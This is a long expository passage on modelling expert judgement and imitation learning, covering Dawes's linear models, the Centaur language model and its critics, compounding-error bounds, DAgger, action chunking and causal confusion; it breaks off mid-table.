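An equation can agree this closely with a judge and still leave open how the judge thinks. Hoffman made this point with the word *paramorphic*, which he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have different crystal structures but the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Calcite that has formed from aragonite is known as its paramorph. Hoffman notes that X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) likewise give identical answers when X and Y are positive, which is the problem Buller raised with Flanagan's number sequence. This did not worry Hoffman much, because he thought a model that predicted judgements and led to testable consequences was description enough for science.

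But a weighted sum can also closely match rules that combine features in a very different way. In an experiment that Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson published in 1961, people learned to estimate the "value" of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for the three features. Every term is a product, so the effect of each feature depends on the other two. Yet *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that an equally weighted sum of the three features has a correlation of .97 with the true values. The correlation is this high almost entirely because, over the range of the experiment, the rule and the sum both rise whenever any feature rises. A weighted sum that fits a judge's outputs well is therefore weak evidence that the judge is adding up features.

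This complicates one of Hoffman's own findings. A counselling psychologist, D, rated people's sociability from eight test scores and gave a long account of how he did it. He said that some scores mattered only in pairs and that most mattered only when they were extreme. Hoffman built an equation with these features, and its predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated .91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that he had a sample of one. The ellipses suggest that D may instead have been using patterns all along. If so, a plain sum could still have fitted well, and Hoffman may have translated D's words into algebra poorly.

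### Almost any weights will do

Goldberg and others thought that the model did well because it distilled the judge's policy from erratic behaviour. Dawes saw that this needed a further test. If the judge's weights are what matters, they should do better than weights from nowhere in particular. He and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each of several tasks, fixing only whether a higher score on each cue should count for or against. They also tried weighting all the cues equally. These are the average correlations with the true outcomes:

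| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, as predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, as predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

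The judges' own weights predicted clearly better than random ones only for the ellipses, and equal weights predicted best in every case. Dawes attributes this to what he calls a flat maximum, meaning that large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X and 2X + Y does the reverse, yet the two sums have a correlation of .80. The correlation is even higher if the cues are positively correlated.

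A model's accuracy in predicting outcomes is therefore no evidence that it has captured the judge's policy, beyond which cues the judge uses and whether each one raises or lowers the rating. The table covers only the prediction of outcomes, so it doesn't show that random weights would predict the judge's ratings equally well. But the flat maximum also makes it harder to identify the judge's weights from the ratings, since quite different weights can fit the same ratings almost equally well.

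Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. His best example is a study that Hillel Einhorn published in 1972. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long they survived. But the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them statistically. A clone that faithfully reproduced the overall ratings would have been useless for predicting survival, because the doctors' valuable expertise was in their observations, which a clone takes as its input.

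How well a model of a judge performs also depends on the form of its inputs. Dawes knew of one published case in which judges beat their models. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and their models 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled those ratios and refitted the models to the same officers' judgments. After that, 72% of the models beat their officers.

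### Regression and process tracing

An alternative to modelling a judge's outputs is *process tracing*, in which a researcher follows what someone attends to while making a decision, often by having them think aloud, and writes the steps as a program. Benjamin Kleinmuntz did this in the 1960s with clinicians who talked into a tape recorder as they made diagnoses. The programs he derived were branching sequences of tests rather than weighted sums.

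In *Linear regression and process-tracing models of judgment* (1979), Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz argued that regression and process-tracing models were less opposed than they appeared, and that they described the same judgement at different levels of detail. A regression equation summarises how cues trade off over many cases, while a process trace follows the search through a single case.

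Overlap between the cues helps explain how both can be right. A nurse might check breathing or pulse, whichever she notices first, and send the patient in as soon as either looks bad. Very sick patients usually have both problems, so an equation fitted to her decisions will give some weight to each and predict her well, although she never balances one against the other. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge this weakness of the lens model, which gives a person one set of weights for all cases even if the person relies on different cues in different cases.

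If the equation replaces the nurse, the difference between them matters when fast breathing and a fast pulse don't occur together. A patient on beta-blockers, for example, may be breathing fast with a normal pulse. With one bad sign and one good one, the equation may give a middling score, and the patient would have to wait. The nurse, if she notices the breathing first, sends the patient in.

### Centaur

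Language models have revived this argument on a much larger scale. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The collection covers gambling games, memory tests and category learning, among other tasks, and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. The training objective counted only the participants' responses, so the resulting model, Centaur, is a clone in the sense used here, though it copies a whole population instead of a single expert.

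Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants they had kept out of training. Its average log-likelihood was −0.44 per response, compared with −0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means that Centaur gave the choice a person made a probability of roughly 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. It also beat a specialised model on tasks that differed from its training data: a familiar task with a new cover story about magic carpets, and a gambling game with three options when the closest games in training had two.

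They also ran a harder test, feeding Centaur's own choices back to it instead of a real participant's. In one gambling game, it earned about as much as people do and explored the options in a similar way. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who had no part in the study, told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur was the first model able to do all these tasks "just like a human subject".

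Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what this implies. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in people's successive choices. Centaur could outperform the specialised models with no description of the task, and on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

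In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat those models on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand the instructions.

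The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Centaur's fit dropped significantly under every change, so it was making some use of the missing text. The order to press J came with a record of a participant who had plainly not been obeying it, so it was reasonable to predict that the participant would go on ignoring it. The experiment does show that Centaur can beat the specialised models without the information a person would need to do the task, so its lead over them is poor evidence that it does the task as people do.

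In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) in effect made Dawes's comparison with random weights. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards, without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If models without this training do equally well, a close fit cannot show that the training gave Centaur human-like mechanisms. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring such mechanisms from a close fit the "ascription fallacy".

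Other critics object to the whole approach. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur was much worse at predicting an artificial agent's choices (35%) than people's (64%). This shows that Centaur is tuned to people, but not that the same method would fail if trained on the agent. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions.

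Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory, and they partly answer the objection that prediction is not explanation with a case study of how it could help to find one. People had chosen between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They combined the two considerations in a weighted average, which fitted as well as Centaur and was easy to understand.

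Here the clone measured how much of people's behaviour was predictable, and so how much an explanation still had to account for. Dawes's random weights could not have measured this, because they contain no information about an individual's choices. But the evidence for the new rule is still its fit to people's choices, and the rule is also a weighted average, so Hoffman's warning about paramorphic models applies to it too.

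## What is guaranteed once the clone acts on its own

Goldberg's equations rated patients whom someone else had chosen, and a bad rating of one patient had no effect on who came next. Over a whole shift at the triage desk, a clone's mistakes affect who comes next and can produce cases that the nurse's records don't cover. The clone is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from the records. Because of this *compounding error*, a clone with a low error rate on recorded cases may still perform badly when it acts on its own. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a robot's success in use also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it will meet.

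Pomerleau and Arentz dealt with the problem through engineering. Theorists have tried to work out how much damage it can do, given how often the clone errs on the expert's own cases.

### The εT² bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the possible damage from a clone's mistakes grows with the square of the horizon, the number of decisions in an episode. Suppose each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, so that the total over an episode of T decisions is at most T. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Then the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

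1. Write ε_t for the error rate at decision t. Since ε is the average of these, ε₁ + … + ε_T = Tε.

2. Until its first disagreement with the expert, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it has seen what the expert would have seen. The probability that the first disagreement comes at decision t is therefore at most ε_t.

3. After that, we know nothing about the clone's behaviour. At worst, every remaining decision costs 1 where the expert's would have cost 0, which adds at most T.

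4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε₁ + … + Tε_T, which is T × Tε = εT².

If J stands for the expected total cost of an episode, then J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

If a clone agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) over episodes of T = 1,000 decisions, the bound on its extra cost is εT² = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. An episode's total cost cannot exceed 1,000, so the bound rules nothing out. A bound of order εT would allow an extra cost of only 1.

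The larger figure can be reached. A clone that always gets the first decision wrong, but otherwise copies the expert perfectly on the expert's cases, has an error rate of 0.001, yet it could get all 1,000 decisions wrong when it acts on its own. If the clone's errors were instead independent and evenly spread, it would get through 37% of episodes without any mistake, and on average 368 of the 1,000 decisions would come at or after its first one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow like εT². Improving the bound requires assuming more about the task or collecting different data.

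### DAgger

Ross and colleagues did both. Their assumption concerns u, the most harm one mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car has drifted slightly out of its lane, the expert can steer it back, so u is small. On a cliff road, the expert may take over too late to prevent a crash, so u may be large.

Suppose the clone makes the first t decisions of an episode and the expert makes the rest. Moving the handover one decision later changes the cost only if the two disagree about that decision, and then by at most u. Going from an episode run entirely by the expert to one run entirely by the clone takes T such moves, so the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and the earlier numbers, this bound is 5. If u is as large as T, the bound is again 1,000.

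In this argument, though, ε is the error rate in the situations that the *clone* gets into, and the expert's recordings cannot tell us what that is. The DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation) collects the missing data:

1. Record the expert and train a clone as usual.
2. Let the clone act, and log the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
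4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone on everything, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the version that did best in testing. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one version has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected. This bound is therefore small only if some available policy closely matches the expert, even in the unusual situations that early clones reached.

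One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Plain cloning did not improve as a person recorded more laps, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The plain clone often got stuck against one, because no recording covered that position. DAgger's clones got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those moments, and the clones learned to get out.

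The gain was smaller in a test on handwriting, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its last guess to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A mistake could affect only one small part of the next input, so errors had little chance to compound.

DAgger takes up the expert's time and requires letting the clone make mistakes. The proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds if each round has only a few episodes, which is 25 million in the example above, although 15 were enough for the kart. The expert also has to judge situations that the clone got into, which may be hard for the sub-cognitive skills that Sammut had in mind. Early clones will act badly while they are in control, which is acceptable in a racing game, but no hospital would let an untested program turn patients away to find out what happens to them.

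### When the horizon drops out

The εT² argument starts from an error rate per decision, which is the same whether the clone makes ten mistakes in one episode or one mistake in each of ten episodes. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that the dependence on the horizon can disappear for a clone trained with log loss, the negative of the log-likelihood objective. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the improvement comes from measuring error over whole episodes.

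A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose that the expert never acts at random and is one of a million candidate policies, none of which acts at random either. Log loss is infinite for a candidate that gives even one recorded action a probability of zero, so training keeps only candidates that reproduce every recorded episode in full. A candidate that would depart from the expert in a fraction δ of episodes survives n recordings with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). With n = 1,000, we can be 99% sure that every survivor departs from the expert in at most

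ln(1,000,000 / 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 1.8%

of episodes. The number of decisions in an episode appears nowhere in this calculation. If an episode can cost at most 1 in total, the extra cost is at most 0.018, whether T is 10 or 10,000.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The recordings are complete, independent episodes from the same environment and starting conditions as those in use.

- The expert's policy is among the candidates (realisability), which also means that the expert relied on nothing the recording leaves out.

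- The set of candidates does not become richer as T grows. One rule for all decisions satisfies this, but a separate rule for each decision does not.

- The total cost of an episode has a fixed ceiling. If every decision can cost up to 1, the ceiling is T, and the bound grows in proportion to T again.

- The expert does not act at random. Otherwise, the extra cost generally shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate, like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

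These conditions fit a board game or a form with two boxes reasonably well. Even in the worst case of the fourth condition, linear growth in T is far better than quadratic growth.

### Steering angles never match exactly

Every argument so far depends on counting the decisions on which the clone and the expert choose the same action. With steering angles, they essentially never do. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner who sees n exact examples of a smooth curve. The learner can estimate the curve to within about 1/n, but the probability of hitting its exact value at a new point is zero, so on a strict count ε is 1 however good the clone is.

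The obvious remedy is to measure how far apart the two actions are, and to hope that small differences stay small. Control engineers have a strict condition for this, *exponential incremental stability*. If two copies of a system start at x₁ and x₁′ and receive the inputs u_k and u_k′, then

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ_k Cρ^{t−k}‖u_k − u_k′‖,

with C at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. In other words, the effect of any push eventually fades by a constant factor at each step.

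Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even when the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. In the family of problems they constructed, collecting more data can make the error on the expert's situations arbitrarily small. But for any learning method that produces a simple policy, at least one problem in the family makes the error when the clone acts on its own at least about 1.05ᵀ times larger, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of decisions. This factor is about 130 over 100 decisions and 17,000 over 200.

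A toy example shows how a stable system and a sensible expert can produce an unstable clone. Let x be a vehicle's distance from its proper line and u the steering. In world A the next distance is 0.9x + 0.5u, and in world B, where the controls are reversed, it is 0.9x − 0.5u. Without steering, the vehicle drifts back to the line in both worlds. The expert in A steers u = −0.4x and the expert in B steers u = 0.4x, so each shrinks the distance to 0.7x at every step. But A's rule used in world B gives 0.9x + 0.2x = 1.1x, and after 100 steps the distance has grown nearly 14,000 times. If both experts drive perfectly and x is always 0, their recordings are identical, and the clone may learn the wrong rule. In this example the clone could avoid that risk by not steering. The construction in the proof rules this out, because a policy that did nothing would clearly contradict the recordings.

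The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including those that infer the expert's goals. It applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. It concerns the worst problem in a family, so it doesn't imply that a typical robot behaves this way. If the system itself may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy of any kind will have exponentially growing error on at least one problem. They also prove that ordinary cloning keeps the error under control when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, which fits Arentz's experience with pilots in disturbed air.

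### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

In most recent robot systems, the policy takes one observation, predicts a *chunk* of several actions, and carries them out before observing again, so the robot is often acting on old information. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking can nevertheless remove the exponential growth in error if the system is stable when left alone.

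In the toy example, suppose that the clone in world B sees the distance x, plans k actions as if it were in world A, and carries them all out. The distance is then (2 × 0.9ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ)x. For k = 1 this is 1.1x, as before. For k = 5 it is 1.01x, for k = 6 it is 0.95x, and for k = 10 it is 0.67x. The clone is still just as wrong about the world, but it reacts to its own errors less often, and the system's natural stability shrinks them in between.

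In the general theorem, too, the chunk has to exceed a minimum length, which depends only logarithmically on the constants that describe the system and the policy. Beyond that length, the clone's error when it acts on its own is at most a constant multiple of its error on the recordings, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. This bound requires the robot to carry out the chunk, so it does not apply if the robot predicts ten actions and uses only the first.

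For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues add small random errors to the expert's commands during demonstrations, before the equipment carries them out, but log the commands the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Some demonstrations must be free of noise, because a clone trained only on disturbed ones learns a slightly displaced path. The guarantee assumes that the expert can recover from small pushes and that the expert and the system both respond smoothly. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of recording and never has to give control to a half-trained clone.

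### What later experiments found

Robots do better with chunks in practice, but stability may not be the main reason. In August 2026 Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues asked *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They compared chunks with a *delayed* policy, which makes a fresh decision at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. The figures are success rates, in per cent, on simulated robot-arm tasks:

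| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, acting on older observations provided most or all of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons. An earlier observation contains less of the clone's own accumulated error, and for smooth systems they prove the same bound on compounding error for delayed policies as for chunks. People also act with a delay. In Libero-90, the best predictor of a demonstrator's action was the observation from about ten steps before. The autopilots in *Learning to Fly* had a built-in lag, so they were also delayed policies.

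A fixed delay was not enough for Tool Hang, a task that demands high precision, but choosing the delay at random at each step recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy, by learning to predict actions from many different delays, gains some of the robustness of a group of models whose errors partly cancel.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal nudged one action and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank, usually over the next 24 steps. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage when the robot carried on with its planned actions, and replanning at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. This does not refute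 the assumption, because the constant C allows a deviation to grow for a while before it fades, as it does for the first two steps in the toy example, and Goyal found that growth was concentrated early on. But it does mean that an engineer cannot assume stability just because chunking works.

The controller that drives a robot's joints also affects how errors build up. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose policy gives target positions to a separate controller of this kind. The bound on the probability of failure depends on the clone's error on held-out recordings multiplied by how much the controller amplifies that error. An engineer who chooses controller settings by the held-out error alone may therefore pick the wrong ones.

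### An imitator that asks first

All these guarantees apply to tasks that restart after each episode. Some mistakes make a restart impossible, as when a driver wrecks their only car. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for a single unbroken run. It hands a decision to the expert whenever it is too unsure what the expert would do.

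The imitator starts with a weighted list of possible models of the expert and adjusts the weights as it sees the expert act. At each decision it uses every model that still has a substantial weight. Suppose that three such models of the nurse put the probability of "now" for a patient at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The imitator takes the lowest probability for each action, which is 0.6 for "now" and 0.1 for "wait". It chooses each action with that probability, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks the nurse to decide. If all three models had given "now" a probability of 0.7, it would not have asked. The imitator can therefore distinguish unpredictability in the nurse's choices from its own uncertainty about the nurse.

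If the models the imitator consults include the true one, its probability of taking any given action without asking the nurse is never higher than her own probability of taking it. Including the times it asks her, each action is at most twice as likely as it would be with her in charge, and an action she would never take has zero probability.

Over a long run, such factors could multiply. Cohen and colleagues prove that they stay limited because the imitator asks less and less often. If θ_t is the probability of asking at decision t, then the expected value of θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … is at most

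|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions, w is the weight the true model had at the start, and α sets how small a model's weight can be before the imitator ignores it. From this they derive what they call *preserving unlikeliness*. For a run of a given length, the probability of an event under the imitator has an upper limit that approaches zero as the event's probability under the expert approaches zero.

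The limit falls very slowly, roughly as the cube of a logarithm, and the constants are huge. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so an imitator that asked every time would take about five quadrillion decisions to reach it. The imitator also has a chance of up to α/w, here 1%, of dropping the true model at some point, after which the protection no longer applies.

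The algorithm did much better in a simulation where Cohen and colleagues had it choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million possible models of the agent. It queried the agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Only three steps in eight involved a request from a client, so it queried the agent on about 4% of those steps. The starting list included the true model by design. Cohen and colleagues name the need for the true model to be on the list as a main weakness, along with the choice of α, and say that this condition will often fail for a real person.

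### The same desk and the same patients

If its assumptions hold, each positive result in this section guarantees that the clone's behaviour, or its performance, will be close to the expert's in the same environment. None of the results requires the expert to be good, so they can all hold for a clone of a bad nurse.

None of the proofs depends on why anyone chose an action. Suppose a program has learned the counting rule from the forecasting nurse's records, and the two disagree about one patient in 1,000 at her desk, or an average of 0.06 patients in a shift of 60. A theorem that needs only a small ε applies to this program just as it would to one that forecasts. At a heart hospital where one patient in 20 is like the woman on beta-blockers, the same program would disagree with her about three times a shift. The theorem would still be true there, but the ε measured at the first hospital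 would be too small.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator can cope with a changing environment, because its guarantee is relative to what the expert would have done in that same environment. The expert must remain available, and the imitator's models must already include how the expert responds to the change. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea of abstaining to a clone whose environment may respond to its actions in ways that differ arbitrarily from the recorded environment. The clone can stop partway through an episode when its predictions can no longer be relied on, and someone else then has to finish the task.

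## When the expert knew something the recording leaves out

The guarantee that does not depend on the horizon assumes that the expert relied only on what is in the recording, but real experts often use other information. A triage nurse notices that a patient's skin is grey, but the form may have no box for it. If it doesn't, more forms won't teach a clone what she saw. The opposite problem is an input that correlates with the expert's decisions without influencing them, such as a coloured wristband that the nurse attaches after she has decided. A clone can learn to rely on the wristband, and more recordings of the same kind correct this slowly or not at all.

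### A coin the clone cannot see

Suppose an expert looks at a fair coin and says "heads" or "tails", earning 1 for naming the side that is up and 0 otherwise. The expert earns 1 every time. The recording contains the expert's words but not the coin. Half the recorded actions are "heads", so the clone with the best log-likelihood says "heads" with probability 0.5. It matches the expert's frequencies exactly and earns

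0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A clone that says "heads" with some other probability p earns 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is also 0.5. More recordings would not change this, because the fit is already as good as it can be. Compounding error isn't the cause, since there is only one decision. Held-out recordings would not reveal the problem either, because log-likelihood doesn't measure earnings and the clone predicts the recordings as well as anyone could without seeing the coin.

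If the expert earned 1 for saying either word, the clone would do as well as the expert without seeing the coin. The hidden coin makes the clone do worse because it affects both what the expert says and the reward for each word.

### When a clone can succeed anyway

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turned this observation into an exact test. In one of their examples, a drone records the speeds and positions of cars on a highway, but a driver also reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a version with yes-or-no variables, the driver scores 1 and a clone that copies the driver's recorded frequencies scores 0.5, as with the coin.

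The test uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects.

1. Draw the diagram, including the hidden variables, the action and the outcome.
2. Erase the arrows that leave the action. Any connection that remains between action and outcome comes from something other than the action's own effects.
3. Look for a set of recorded variables, none of them affected by the action, that blocks every remaining connection. This means that once those variables are fixed, the action carries no further information about the outcome.

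If such a set exists, a clone that copies the expert's action frequencies for each combination of those variables' values will get the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. If none exists, no method is guaranteed to match the expert in every world that fits the diagram.

Ordinary cloning passes the test when the clone's input includes everything the expert sees. A hidden influence is also harmless if it affects the outcome only through the expert's action. Suppose a nurse sends in more borderline patients after a cup of coffee, and the coffee affects them in no other way. A clone can get the same average results by sending in the same overall proportion of borderline patients.

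An engineer can also use the test to identify recorded variables that a clone should ignore. In a simulation based on real highway data, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane. That car reacted to the same tail light and to the weather, which affected the outcome. If it braked with no tail light ahead, the weather was more likely to be the reason, so the tail light and the weather became correlated among cases with the same braking. A clone that ignored the left-hand car matched the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a total difference in probability of 0.002, compared with 0.29 for a clone that used the car's braking.

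Some cases that fail the test can still be solved using the actual probabilities, if the recording includes a later variable through which the action has all of its effect on the outcome. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert succeeds 82% of the time. A clone that took each action as often as the expert does would succeed about 70% of the time, but a policy that always takes the expert's most common action also succeeds 82% of the time.

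### Several decisions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the test to sequences of decisions. They imagine a driver who reacts to car horns, and a self-driving car with cameras but no microphone. If the cameras cover the front, back and sides, the car can see the situations that make other drivers sound their horns, so it doesn't need to hear them. In their yes-or-no version of the example, the driver scores 1, but no clone without the side cameras can score more than 0.5.

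Checking each decision separately is not enough. Another of their examples works like a game with two coins, A and B. The expert sees coin A and names its side. A screen then shows everyone whether the coins match, and the expert repeats the result. The payment is 1 if the two statements together correctly imply coin B's side, so the expert always earns 1. A clone can copy the second statement perfectly, but it has to guess the first, so it earns 0.5 on average. This case still passes an older test for sequences of actions.

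Kumor and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last decision. They replace the expert's rule with the clone's, redraw the diagram, and move to the decision before it. Each decision must either pass the one-step test in the redrawn diagram or have no remaining effect on the outcome. A decision that the clone could not copy can sometimes have no remaining effect because a later action makes up for it.

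They then ran clones in 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four diagrams. When they used the test to choose the inputs, the clone's average result was within about 0.05% of the expert's. Clones that used every available input, or only the inputs that the expert had used, were off by up to 0.27%. These losses are small, whereas the scores of 0.5 come from examples built to be as bad as possible. Missing information may often do much less harm than those examples suggest, but an engineer can't tell from the recording alone which kind of case this is.

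Both tests need the causal diagram, which the recording doesn't supply. Somebody has to know what the expert looks at and what else those things affect. An engineer who wants only a clone may therefore still have to find out how the expert decides.

### Using the past as an instrument

Past events can sometimes stand in for a missing input. If a pilot knows about a crosswind that the log leaves out, a learner can infer it from the pilot's earlier corrections. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use history this way and also allow for noise that the expert doesn't know about.

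Their example is airline pricing. Analysts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasonal demand, which the data leave out. Fluctuating operating costs, which the analysts don't know at the time, then shift the actual price. The recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t,

where s_t is the recorded situation, u_t is what only the expert knows, and e_t is the noise. The noise also affects the situations that follow. A clone trained on the full history h_t therefore learns to predict some of the noise along with the expert's choice.

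The remedy is an *instrument*, a variable that helps to predict the situation but is unrelated to the noise. Shao and colleagues use the part of the history that is at least k steps old, where k is how long the noise lasts. They look for a policy π_h that satisfies

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0,

so that its errors average zero whatever the older history was. Their algorithm first learns to generate the most recent k steps from the older ones. It then trains the policy to predict actions from these generated histories, which are free of the link to the current noise.

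The method assumes that the noise is simply added to the action and that noise from k steps ago is independent of noise now. The engineer must also know k, or an upper limit on it, and generally can't confirm the choice from the data. Shao and colleagues warn that the method does not suit some fields, such as healthcare, where the noise typically does more than add to the action. Their bound on the clone's shortfall also includes a term for the part of the expert's knowledge that can't be inferred from the history. If someone tosses the coin afresh each round, earlier rounds contain no information about the current toss, so the method cannot help.

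Shao and colleagues tested the new method with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In simulated ticket pricing, it came closest to the expert, while ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random, with or without history. The new method's lead shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at k = 20 it did about as well as a method that doesn't try to infer demand. It also did best on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed missing from the recordings. They had added the hidden variables to these simulations, so the results show that the method works when its assumptions hold but don't measure how often that happens.

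### The brake light

A clone can fail even when its input contains everything the expert used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only once the car is braking.

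Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The brake light is off in the first image and on in the other 29, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is right 29 times out of 30. To get the first image right, the network has to recognise a pedestrian, which is much harder to learn. Held-out recordings don't expose the mistake, because the light is on during braking there too. But when the clone is driving, the light comes on only if the clone brakes, so a clone that follows the rule never starts braking. This mistake is called *causal confusion*, and it explains how extra information can make a clone worse.

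De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, comparing clones that also saw the expert's previous action with clones that did not. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the clones had almost no error on held-out recordings, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

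They also reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in a simulator based on a video game, with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
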